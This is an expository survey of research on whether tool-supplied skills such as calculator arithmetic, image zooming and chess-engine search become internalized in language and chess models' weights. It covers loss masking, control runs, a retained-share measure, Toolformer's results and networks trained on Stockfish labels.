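# When skills first supplied by a tool enter a language model's weights

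## How a tool's skill could end up in a model's weights

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using numerical weights set during training. Many models can also call tools, such as a calculator, a Python interpreter, a search engine, or a program that crops images. The tool does part of the work and returns text or an image, which the model reads before continuing. Developers often train models on records of this work. Such training may lead to what researchers call internalization, in which the tool's contribution passes into the weights and the model keeps the skill when the tool is gone.

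Suppose a model multiplies by calling a calculator, and its successor multiplies correctly without one. The calculator may not be the reason, because the successor may also be larger, have trained on more worked arithmetic, or write out more of its steps. Crediting the calculator would require evidence that the successor trained on text the calculator helped produce, and a comparison with a model trained the same way but without the calculator.

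Multiplication is a convenient example because it is easy to state what the weights would have to do. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes one procedure, which is to add up the products of all digit pairs that belong to each column of the result, add the carry from the column to its right, write down the last digit and carry the rest. Because of the carries, each digit depends on every column to its right. For 47 × 86, the units column gives 7 × 6 = 42, so the digit is 2 and the carry is 4. The tens column gives 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 80, plus 4 is 84, so the digit is 4 and the carry is 8. The hundreds column gives 4 × 8 = 32, plus 8 is 40, so the answer is 4042.

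A record of a calculator call contains only the two factors and the product, without the intermediate steps. A right answer also doesn't show which method produced it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that pretrained models do arithmetic through heuristics tied to ranges of inputs and have no circuit dedicated to carrying.

### Elicited and supplied capabilities

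A tool supplies a capability when it does something the weights cannot, and elicits one when it only brings out something the weights can already do. Each label applies to a single checkpoint, a saved state of the model's weights during training. For example, a calculator may supply exact multiplication at one checkpoint but only elicit it at a later one that still calls the calculator without needing it. Internalization is one way a supplied capability can become an elicited one.

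A language model gives almost any string of digits some tiny probability, so "could already do" needs a standard. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose "accessible support", the set of behaviours a model can practically produce on a finite budget of attempts and computation. By this standard, training is elicitation if it makes those behaviours more frequent and creation if it enlarges the set. A common rough check is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

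The distinction matters because elicitation alone can produce very large gains. Li and Liu derive the optimum for reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the original model. Each response's new probability is its original probability times exp(R/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a checkpoint gets a multiplication right once in a thousand attempts, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.1. Training to the optimum raises the odds of a right answer by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, so the model is now right about 96% of the time. Its benchmark score would rise from near zero, although the original weights could already produce the answer. If the original probability had been one in a trillion, the same training would have raised it to only about one in 45 million.

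On the other side, *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) gives a formal argument that tools do supply capabilities. It proves that for some family of problems, a model with an interpreter can practically produce every output that a text-only model can, plus some that the text-only model can't. The proof shows only that such problems exist, so it doesn't establish whether any particular benchmark question is one of them. It also covers only what a system can do while the tool is attached, and leaves open what later training can move into the weights.

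### What a tool trace contains

A tool trace is the record of a model's reasoning, its tool calls and what the tool returned. For 47 × 86, the trace begins with the question. The model writes that it needs an exact product, then writes the expression between markers that open and close a tool call. After the closing marker, the software running the model pauses generation, runs the calculator and pastes in the result, 4042, which is called the observation. The model then resumes with all the preceding text as input and writes its answer. *AgentMath* (2025), a project that trains mathematics models to use Python, puts reasoning, code and interpreter output between different pairs of markers so that software can later identify which tokens came from the model.

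*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop formally. The state at each turn contains the question, the history so far and the memory of the sandbox, the sealed environment in which code runs. Prose is added directly to the history, while code is run first and then added along with its output. Because the sandbox keeps its variables between calls, a model can build up a computation over many turns. The training traces in *AgentMath* average 8.3 calls each.

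Whether training teaches a model to write 4042 by itself, or only to ask for it, depends in part on the loss mask. Training normally scores a model on the probability it gave to each next token, and a loss mask leaves chosen tokens out of the score. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) writes the loss as

L = −Σ mₜ log p(yₜ | everything before t),

where mₜ is 1 for the model's reasoning and tool calls and 0 for the user's text and whatever the tool returned. In the multiplication trace, training then grades the model on requesting 47 × 86, and on reporting 4042 after the calculator has printed it, but never on predicting the printout.

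### Three training routes

The most direct route is distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher's outputs. A stronger model solves problems with the tool, developers discard the failed traces, and the student learns to reproduce the rest token by token. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SpatialCLI* for a vision model with tools that locate objects and measure depth. They recorded a much larger model using the tools, dropped traces with malformed calls, failed executions or wrong answers, and masked the tool results during training. *AgentMath* starts from text-only solutions instead. A teacher model replaces the laborious calculations with code and guesses its output, and a real interpreter's output then replaces the guess.

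A model can also train on its own successful traces. It attempts many problems with the tool, and developers train it on the successful attempts with the same kind of loss. Toolformer, an early tool-using model, learned its calculator calls from its own filtered samples. The mask can work as it does in imitation, but Zhou and colleagues get around it by rewriting each successful trace as plain reasoning, in which a depth reading or an object's position appears as something visible in the picture. The tool's finding is then part of the reasoning instead of an observation, so the model is trained to produce it.

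In reinforcement learning with the tool available, the model attempts the same problem several times without a trace to copy. A checker rewards correct final answers, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the better attempts. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, gives each attempt an "advantage" equal to its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every unmasked token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage.

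The usual reason for masking observations in reinforcement learning is credit assignment. The model did not choose the interpreter's tokens, so it should get neither credit nor blame for them (*SimpleTIR*, 2025). Training can also collapse without the mask. When *Tool-Star* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with search and Python together, the reward fell rapidly to −1 without it. Earlier experiments with a single tool had suggested the opposite, and the paper tentatively attributes the difference to feedback from several tools making training less stable.

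### How a masked skill could still be learned

Even if training never grades a model on the calculator's output, the model can still learn arithmetic in several ways, though it can learn more through some than others.

The mask removes observations from the score, but the model still reads them, and the tokens it writes afterwards depend on them. *MulFeRL* (2026) makes this point about written feedback. So the model does train on reasoning that follows from correct results. When the result is a bare product such as 4042, this probably teaches little, because the easiest way to predict the number when it appears again is to copy it. The tokens before the call are more promising. A model that estimates "a little over 4,000", or breaks a hard problem into parts before computing any of them, is practising a skill it can use without the tool.

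A tool's skill can also enter the weights through reinforcement learning, because a model with a tool does not always call it. Attempts that skip the tool earn rewards too, so direct reasoning improves alongside tool use. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes a vision agent that used its zoom tool in roughly 20% of cases early in training and later almost stopped using it.

A tool can also let a model learn from problems that are otherwise too hard for it. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *AgentMath* discards such groups of attempts for this reason. With a calculator, the model might succeed in two of the eight. Training then reinforces all the reasoning in those two attempts, including the choice of method, which the model can make without a calculator.

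Theory gives some support for going further. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an agent which performs well enough across a varied enough set of goals must encode an accurate predictive model of its environment in its policy, even if nobody trained it to make predictions. For a tool-using model, that environment includes the interpreter. But a model that uses a calculator for every multiplication can perform very well while encoding only the fact that calculators return products, so the theorem gives no reason to expect multiplication tables in its weights.

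Sometimes a model learns only the outward form of tool use. Cheng and colleagues found that a student trained only on Python traces kept writing programs when it had no interpreter, made up their outputs, and reasoned from those made-up results. In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) deliberately unmask the tool's outputs and add a separate loss term for predicting them, then gradually withdraw the tool during reinforcement learning.

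### Measuring what stays

Tool-free accuracy is a model's accuracy when it has no tool, and with-tool accuracy is its accuracy when it may call one. The tool gap is with-tool accuracy minus tool-free accuracy, and both must be measured at the same checkpoint. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, measure all three at regular points in training. They use the fact that the change in with-tool accuracy equals the change in tool-free accuracy plus the change in the tool gap.

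An invented example shows why this is useful. A model scores 20% on a set of multiplication problems without a calculator and 55% with one. After training with the calculator, it scores 48% without it and 90% with it. The score with the calculator has risen by 35 points. But the score without it has risen by 28, so only 7 of the 35 points come from a wider gap between the two scores, which grew from 35 points to 42.

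How much of this is internalization? Suppose that another copy of the starting model trains on the same problems in the same way, but without the calculator, and reaches 34%. That copy is the control run. Internalization is the rise in tool-free ability beyond what the control run achieves, which in this case is 14 points. To compare cases with one another it helps to express this as a retained share:

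retained share = (F − B) / (W − B),

where F and W are the tool-free and with-tool accuracies of the checkpoint that trained with the tool, and B is the tool-free accuracy of the baseline. With the control run as baseline the share is (48 − 34) / (90 − 34), or 25%. With the starting model as baseline it is (48 − 20) / (90 − 20), or 40%. The second figure counts ordinary learning as if it had come from the calculator. As long as the control run improves on the starting model, and the tool still helps, a share measured from the starting model will always be the higher of the two.

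This matters for published results, which often include a starting model but no control run. On MindCube, a test of spatial reasoning, Zhou and colleagues raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 29.3% to 84.6% with tools and 73.8% without them. Measured from the starting model, about 80% of the gain remains without tools, a figure best read as an upper limit.

The ratio is also unstable when W is close to B, because a few answers either way can change it greatly. The tool gap can even be negative. Cheng and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of hard mathematics problems, and it scored 66% without Python and 58% with it. The model made almost no calls, so merely having the tool available lowered its score. The gap is a net figure, in which problems the model solves only with the tool offset those it solves only without it.

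Cui and colleagues use a measure similar to retained share but calculated question by question. Their "internalization rate" is the fraction of tool-repairable questions that, without tools, the control checkpoint fails and the tool-trained checkpoint solves. The rate does not subtract questions that only the control checkpoint solves, so chance differences between two equally good models would produce a rate above zero. It therefore needs to be compared with a noise floor, which they put at about 0.02.

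### Other explanations of a tool-free gain

The most important alternative to internalization is ordinary learning from the tasks. A model that trains on thousands of multiplication problems with known answers may get better at multiplication with or without a calculator. To separate the two explanations, the control run uses the same problems, rewards and number of steps but no tool, so any improvement it produces did not require the tool.

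A control run, in which the model trains without the tool, can change the conclusion. Ma and colleagues ran one for each of two vision models with a zoom tool. When tested without the tool, both control models scored within a percentage point of their tool-trained counterparts. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, an otherwise identical agent that could never zoom finished at 58.1%, 1.1% below the agent that could. The paper interprets the early zooming as a temporary aid to training. That may be right, but a difference of about a point could come from chance variation between runs. An effect this small needs repeated runs, such as the four that Cui and colleagues did for each of their variants.

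Control runs are harder to build for imitation than for reinforcement learning. A teacher without a tool solves fewer problems and writes different solutions, so removing the tool also changes the student's training data. Keeping only the problems that the teacher can solve both with and without the tool makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes the problems where the tool mattered most.

Better answer formatting is another common explanation for higher scores. Automatic graders look for answers in a set place, and a model that learns to put them there scores higher without reasoning any better. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) separates formatting gains from reasoning gains by grading answers both strictly and leniently. Short training mostly improved formatting. When training continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, lenient accuracy also rose, from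 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a modest real gain in reasoning. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) documents a surprising rule in the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math. If the correct answer is a letter and the code has not extracted one, it goes back and reads a letter from the text.

Memorized answers to leaked test items can also look like a new skill. If 47 × 86 was in the training set, the model may remember 4042 instead of calculating it. *AgentMath* removes training problems that share wording with its test sets, then uses a second model to find and remove those that are close in meaning. Ma and colleagues exclude any training image whose visual fingerprint nearly matches that of a test image. Training a control model on the same problems exposes both models to the same leaked questions, but this doesn't help if the leak is in the teacher's tool traces, which only one of them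 sees.

Longer reasoning is the hardest of these to classify. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared a base model with its reinforcement-trained version on competition problems and found that the trained model wrote longer responses and used the word "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, up from 0.3. A model that learns to write out long multiplication column by column will become more accurate without the tool, even if it could always do each small step. By the standard of accessible support, this gain is elicitation. But if the control run never learns to write out the steps, training with the tool caused the gain, which then counts as internalization in the sense used above. Comparing the two models at equal response length at least shows how much of the gain depends on the extra text.

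### Knowing a tool and doing its work

"Internalizing a tool" has two easily confused meanings in the literature. A model may learn what a tool computes, or it may learn which tools exist, what they are for and how to call them. Tool-Internalized Reasoning (TInR) refers to the second kind of learning. Models with many tools normally need the tools' documentation in their prompt, which is slow and eventually exceeds the prompt's length limit. In *TInR*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) put that documentation in the model's weights instead.

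One method gives each tool its own new token. The model first learns to name the token from the tool's documentation, to recite the documentation from the token, and to go directly from a user's request to the right call. It then learns to imitate correct reasoning traces in which these tokens replace the tools' names. After that, reinforcement learning rewards it for choosing the right tools and filling in the right parameters. On requests from a collection outside the training data, the model produced exactly correct calls 26.0% of the time, against 22.0% for ToolGen, an earlier system that also represents tools as tokens. Its speed stays constant as tools are added, and beyond about 100 tools it is faster than a comparison model that reads documentation from the prompt.

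A TInR model still has to run its tools, however. Even if its weights hold everything about a calculator, the model has a token that calls the calculator, and without the calculator it can do no more arithmetic than before. Even the documentation may not have moved completely into the weights. When Xu and colleagues altered the names and descriptions of tools and parameters, accuracy fell only from 61.3% to 58.3%, and they attribute this to a step in which the model can refer to documentation before it fills in the parameters. That is somewhat at odds with the claim that everything is in the weights.

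### Whether the evidence is already in the input

Some tools do work that a model could in principle do itself, while others supply information it could not otherwise have. A calculator multiplying 47 × 86 needs only the numbers in the question. Cui and colleagues call such cases computation-bound. A question about last night's football score is information-bound, because the model's input lacks the evidence and a search engine has to fetch it. Better reasoning would not produce the score, and although training can store facts, it cannot store the results of matches not yet played.

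In *Zooming without Zooming*, Wei, He and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction by asking whether a model could predict the tool's output from what it already has. They class web search as unpredictable, and operations such as flipping, rotating and zooming into an image, or estimating depth, as predictable. They argue that only the benefits of the predictable operations can move into the weights.

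Even with the same tool, a question can be computation-bound or information-bound depending on the resolution of the input. Vision models often shrink a large photograph before processing it. If a street sign is still legible in the shrunken version, enlarging it is a convenience, and a question about the sign is computation-bound. If the sign has become a smudge, a tool that crops the original file recovers detail the model never received, and the question is information-bound. Cui and colleagues distinguish the two cases by rerunning the tool on the picture as the model receives it.

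When a task is computation-bound, internalization is possible but not necessarily likely. The question fully determines the product of two 300-digit numbers, as it does the output of a program that runs for a week. Whether a model can learn to do such tasks without the tool depends on how much computation its weights can carry out and how much working it has room to write down.

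## Toolformer with its calculator switched off

*Toolformer* (2023), an early experiment on tool use, includes most of what is needed to measure internalization. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues taught GPT-J, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, to call five tools, including a calculator and a calendar. Their goal was to improve tool use, but for comparison they also tested the model with its calls switched off and trained a second copy of GPT-J on web text without calls. That copy can serve as a control.

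### Web text with calculator calls

GPT-J wrote its own training examples. Given a prompt with a few handwritten demonstrations and a passage from the web, it inserted tool calls where a result might help. In a passage about the temperature of Venus, it put Calculator(735 / 499) just before the figure 1.47. In another passage, which mentioned 85 patients and, in brackets, 23%, it inserted a meaningless call to divide 85 by 23.

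To weed out such calls, Schick and colleagues ran every call and checked whether the result made the following text easier to predict. They computed GPT-J's loss on the next five tokens given the call and its result, weighting the nearest tokens most heavily. They compared this with the lower of the losses with no call and with the call but no result. They kept a call if its result cut the loss by at least a fixed threshold. The loosest threshold the paper lists is 0.5, which corresponds to a rise of about 65% in the typical probability of those tokens. The Venus call cut the loss by 1.59, while the call about the patients raised it by 0.02.

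Calculator calls therefore tended to survive the filter only where GPT-J could not already predict the number. Fine-tuning then used the ordinary next-token loss on the surviving passages, with calls and results left in. Because there was no loss mask, this trained the model both to make the call and to predict the result, 1.47. That should favour internalization, although the text never showed the steps of the division.

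### Scores with and without the calculator

The mathematics tests were ASDiv, SVAMP and MAWPS, three collections of short arithmetic word problems. Schick and colleagues also wrote a set of date questions, such as which day of the week it was 30 days ago. They switched the tools off by setting to zero the probability of the token that opens a tool call. The scores are percentages.

| | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS | Date questions |
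|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 7.5 | 5.2 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| GPT-J trained on web text without calls | 9.6 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 2.9 |
| Toolformer, calls disabled | 14.8 | 6.3 | 15.0 | 5.9 |
| Toolformer | 40.4 | 29.4 | 44.0 | 27.3 |
| Retained share | 17% | 5% | 16% | 12% |

With the copy without calls as the baseline, the retained share on ASDiv is (14.8 − 9.6) / (40.4 − 9.6), or about 17%. Toolformer had called the calculator on 97.9% of the mathematics problems, and most of the improvement disappeared when the calculator was switched off. The remaining gain was still noticeable for a model this size. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, scored 14.0% on ASDiv, compared with 14.8% for the disabled Toolformer, though GPT-3 did better on SVAMP and MAWPS.

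Schick and colleagues "surmise" that the remaining gain came from training on "many examples of API calls [tool calls] and their results", and that this improved the model's "own mathematical capabilities". This is possible, but few of those examples involved the calculator. More than a million documents yielded 3,680 passages with useful calculator calls at the loosest listed threshold, about 1% of the passages for all five tools. The strictest threshold left 138.

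The scoring method may explain part of the gain. The grader took the first number in the model's output as its answer, or the first number after an equals sign if the output contained an equation. A model that begins by repeating the numbers in the question is therefore marked wrong even if it later reaches the right answer. Toolformer was trained on passages in which the result of a calculation comes immediately before the text that uses it, so it may simply have learned to give a result sooner.

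The control is also an inexact comparison. Schick and colleagues dropped passages left with no calls after filtering, and they acknowledge that this changed the mix of text. If the control copy trained on the unfiltered collection, as the paper's definitions imply, then Toolformer saw a higher proportion of passages in which one number follows from others, which alone could have improved its arithmetic. The two models predicted ordinary web text equally well, but this is weak evidence about their arithmetic.

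The experiment also did not include repeated training runs, so the size of chance variation is unknown. A multilingual question-answering test gives some idea of it. With calls disabled, Toolformer beat the control by 4.1 points on Spanish questions and lost to it by 3.0 on German ones. The gains on ASDiv and MAWPS, 5.2 and 5.7 points, are only somewhat larger, and the gain on SVAMP is just 1.3 points.

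The date questions are the most useful check because they are information-bound, meaning their answers depend on today's date, which the weights cannot hold. The calculation still gives them a retained share of 12%. Toolformer had trained on tens of thousands of passages with calendar calls, which may have made it more likely to answer with a date or a weekday. A guessed weekday is right one time in seven. Sums are harder to guess, so the comparison with the mathematics scores is rough. Still, a share of this size can arise when the tool's contribution cannot have entered the weights. The 5% to 17% on mathematics is therefore best read as an upper limit on how much of the calculator's contribution the weights retained.

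### Removing the written steps of multiplication

Other researchers have since put multiplication into a small model's weights on purpose, using very different training data. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained a model to write out every step of its working, known as chain of thought (CoT), then removed the steps a few at a time.

In the training examples, the working for 47 × 86 consists of 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 80 = 3,760. The model writes numbers with the last digit first, because carrying runs in that direction, so it learns to produce 2 8 2 + 0 6 7 3 and then the answer, 2 4 0 4. The next stage of training removes the first token of the working, so the model must start from 8 2 + 0 6 7 3. Later stages remove more tokens, until the model has to go directly from the question to the answer. Each stage adds only a little to what the model must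 compute internally.

Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens of working per pass through the data, and reset the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, at each removal. They also occasionally removed more tokens than scheduled, to prepare the model for the next stage. When the model multiplied seven-digit numbers, accuracy was lower if they skipped the resets or the extra removals, removed sixteen tokens per pass, or removed the working from the end instead of the beginning.

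With this training, GPT-2 Small, a model with only 117 million parameters, multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time without writing any steps. It had trained on 808,000 problems of that length, out of roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ possible pairs, so it cannot have memorized the answers. A copy trained only on questions and answers got none right. With four-digit factors, a copy trained the same way got 29% right, compared with 100% for gradual removal.

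If the written working counts as the tool, these figures give a retained share of about 99% for nine-digit factors. With eleven-digit factors, the model stayed above 70% accuracy only while it still wrote out some of the steps. On grade-school word problems, the retained share varied widely between models. Mistral 7B, which is about the size of GPT-J, scored 68% with written steps, 51% after the steps were removed and 38% when it had never been trained on them, a share of about 43%. For Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion parameters, the share was only about 7%.

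*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an earlier method, in which an emulator learns to predict a teacher model's hidden states as the teacher writes out its working. With this method, GPT-2 Small reached 97% accuracy when multiplying four-digit numbers but only 10% with five-digit numbers.

### What the trained network computes

Training by gradual removal produces a method closer to the schoolbook procedure than to the heuristics of ordinary pretrained models. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* examines a tiny two-layer network trained from scratch on 80,800 problems with four-digit factors. The network reached 100% accuracy on new problems when trained by gradual removal, but stayed at about 1% when trained on questions and answers alone. A twelve-layer version trained on questions and answers alone also stayed at about 1%.

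The successful network works in two stages, using attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. In the first layer, a head typically looks at one digit from each factor and stores a representation of their product. In the second layer, other heads return to those positions and collect the products that belong to the current column. The third digit from the right, for example, depends on three products from its own column and the carry from the two columns to its right. The researchers could also use a simple linear formula to read each column's running total, including the incoming carry, from the network's internal states (84 for the tens column of 47 × 86). The same formula worked much less well on the network that had failed.

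The successful network's internal states for the ten digits also lie roughly at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. The failed network shows no such pattern. It learned the first digit of the product and the last three, but never the four in between, even with further training. It got about 81% of individual digits right but almost no complete answers.

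To test this diagnosis, the researchers trained the network without any written steps but added a second loss term for predicting the running total at each digit. Accuracy rose to 99%. The network had failed earlier because nothing in its training pushed it to compute the running totals.

A calculator returns only the product, so training a model on its results resembles training it on bare questions and answers, which the tiny network failed to learn from. Larger models can get further on bare answers. Deng and colleagues cite MathGLM-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model trained specifically on arithmetic, which reached 95% accuracy multiplying four-digit numbers and 90% multiplying five-digit ones without writing steps. So a calculator's results could in principle teach multiplication, but a few thousand of them, mixed into web text, are unlikely to have taught GPT-J much of it.

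*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the obstacle is the usual format, which writes numbers in a single line, rather than multiplication itself. On its account, distant digits seem to depend on one another only because of this format. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough to multiply.

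*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) applied a similar idea to a pretrained model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The model looks at three cells of a worksheet at a time and outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation. Only 2,446 such views can occur across all the procedures it learned, which include long division and square roots. The model handled 12 of them correctly before training and all of them afterwards. Mohsenvand proved that this makes its results exact for numbers of any length, provided that the surrounding program is correct. The digit products and carries are now in the weights, but that program still does much of the bookkeeping, including storing the worksheet and moving the view.

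### How well recent models multiply without tools

For recent models, accuracy without a calculator depends heavily on how much they write before answering. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, gave eight leading models multiplications with up to 15 significant digits per number and told them not to use tools. Their score is roughly the fraction of the answer's digits that are correct before the first error. GPT-5 scored 99.5% at its maximum reasoning setting and 30.9% at its minimum, or about the first four or five digits out of 15. Reasoning models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. Kreitner and colleagues could not rule out that the commercial models secretly used a tool, so they treat those scores as upper limits.

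Models that must answer at once still do badly, even at addition. In a test reported in *AI-rithmetic* (2026), leading models from 2025 had to add two numbers and write only the answer. Most already made errors at 20 digits, and accuracy fell markedly as the numbers grew for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that Qwen3.5-2B multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 26.5% of the time, and Gemma 4 E2B did so 2.6% of the time.

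Qwen3.5-2B's mistakes suggest that it partly knows the procedure. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. That fits a representation that separates odd digits from even ones, as the pentagonal prism does. But the effect was much weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B and absent from the Llama and Gemma models, so it is not a general feature of how language models multiply.

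When they can write out their working, the best models of late 2026 make no errors on products of moderate length. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand gave several models 20 multiplications at each of six lengths, from 2 to 20 digits per factor. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, all on high reasoning settings, got all 120 right, as did the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Five other open models solved between 2 and 7 of the 20 longest problems, most of them failing mainly because they ran out of tokens. A hidden calculator probably doesn't explain the perfect scores, because GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 also got a few sums of 300 or 1,000 digits wrong, which a calculator would have added correctly.

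These results don't show that calculator traces taught the models to multiply, because none of the tests includes a control run like the one for Toolformer. GPT-5's two scores came from the same model at different reasoning settings, so by the standard of accessible support, most of its accuracy came from an ability it already had, which longer reasoning elicited.

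## Chess networks trained on an engine's search

A chess network's training data can be known exactly, whereas nobody outside the companies can say where a commercial language model's arithmetic came from. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first published as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to play chess. The positions came from human games, but every label came from a chess engine, Stockfish 16. The tool in this case is the engine's search, which the trained networks don't use when they play.

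### How Stockfish scores a move

Stockfish searches through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on. At the end of each line, it uses an evaluation function to estimate who is ahead. It then works backwards using a rule called minimax, which selects the best score for Stockfish on its own turns and the worst on the opponent's, so each move is scored against the best defence.

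Alpha-beta pruning lets the engine skip much of this work. Suppose it has found a move that guarantees White an advantage of half a pawn. It then tries a second move and finds that Black's first reply wins a knight. It can drop the second move, because Black's other replies can't make that move any better for White. The search is still very large. In the experiments of *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), an earlier version of Stockfish examined about 70 million positions per second.

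### Fifteen billion labels

Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from the website Lichess and extracted about 530 million different positions. The Stockfish engine then evaluated each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds, producing 15.3 billion scores. This would have taken one copy of it about 24 years.

Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted them to win percentages:

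win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)).

An advantage of one pawn becomes a win percentage of 59%. The network learned to predict which of 128 bins, covering the range from 0% to 100%, contains the win percentage for a given position and move. The largest version has 270 million parameters in 16 layers. To play, it scores every legal move and chooses the one with the highest expected win percentage, without examining the opponent's replies.

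Each label contains only a result, like the product a calculator returns, and none of the lines Stockfish examined. Training on these labels worked, even though a tiny network failed to learn multiplication from bare answers. The amount of data probably helped. Small errors also matter less in chess, because a network that predicts 61% where Stockfish computed 59% will often still pick a good move, whereas one wrong digit makes a product wrong.

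The networks' playing strength also depended on which of Stockfish's results the researchers recorded. With equal numbers of training examples, small networks that learned Stockfish's scores played about 250 rating points better than one that learned only its preferred move. The preferred move alone doesn't show how good the alternatives were.

### How much of the engine's strength remained

Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament between their networks and several engines, including the 50-millisecond version of Stockfish that had labelled the data. They also tested each on 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was right.

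| | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Memorization explains little of this, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. An untrained network would solve almost no puzzles, and against that baseline the retained share is about 96%. The paper has no control network trained on the same games without Stockfish's labels. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model, solved 66.5% of the puzzles, so a fair amount of chess can be learned without these labels. With its score as a rough baseline, the retained share would be 87%.

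The ratings show a larger gap than the puzzle results. The largest network is rated 412 points below the engine it was trained on, so it should score only about 8.5% in games against it. Both are close to the maximum score on puzzles, and each puzzle presents a single position where a winning move is known to exist. In a full game, the network has to avoid a serious mistake on every move.

The paper's best-known figure is the network's rating of 2895 in blitz (fast games) against humans on Lichess. This does not place the network above its teacher, Stockfish, whose Lichess rating of 2713 came from games mainly against bots. Against bots, the network was rated only 2299. The researchers suggest that its two ratings differ because humans resign lost positions where bots keep playing, the two groups' ratings are not comparable, and bots punish tactical errors more reliably. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*,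 Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks, partly because nobody has tested them at classical time controls.

Larger networks and more data both helped. With only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, fitting the training positions at the expense of new ones. With 100,000 games, the overfitting disappeared. The gains from size shrank as the networks grew. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 rating points, and roughly doubling the size again added 40. Giving Stockfish ten times as long per move did not improve the puzzle accuracy of a 9-million-parameter network, which suggests that the network was the limiting factor, at least at that size.

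The network's design also matters. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a 191-million-parameter network on the search results of another engine, Leela Chess Zero. It was rated 2466 on a scale that fixes the 270-million-parameter network at 2299, and used about a third as much computation per move. Some of the gain may come from the different teacher, but in a smaller experiment with the same teacher, a better way of representing the board's geometry by itself added 83 points.

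### What the labels and inputs left out

Some of the network's weaknesses come more from its training labels than from its capacity. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it outputs the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score. Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such cases as 100%, so a mate in three and a mate in five received the same label. In winning positions, the network sometimes switched between plans, and occasionally drew or lost. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network scored them all above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation matched. The network's playing strength therefore depends partly on Stockfish.

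A game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, but the network cannot detect repetition because its input describes only the current board. A program outside the network checks whether a move would trigger the rule and, if so, resets that move's win percentage to 50%. This check cannot help the network plan several moves ahead to avoid the draw.

Tactical errors are closer to a failure to absorb the search itself. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that a single blunder decided most losses to bots. *CHSM8* (2026) still describes networks of this type as making tactical errors that an engine that searches would not. The smallest network's rating against bots also fell from 2054 to 1539 in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces.

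### Whether the network looks ahead

A network could score moves well by recognizing patterns, or by working through future moves inside its layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of the second method in Leela Chess Zero's network, with the engine's search removed. This network had also learned from search, using training data from searches guided by an earlier network. It keeps a separate internal representation for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to study than most networks.

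The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. They then replaced the network's representation of one square at a time with its representation of the same square in a slightly altered position. The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important for choosing the first move. Replacing its representation in a middle layer typically had an effect equivalent to lowering the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%.

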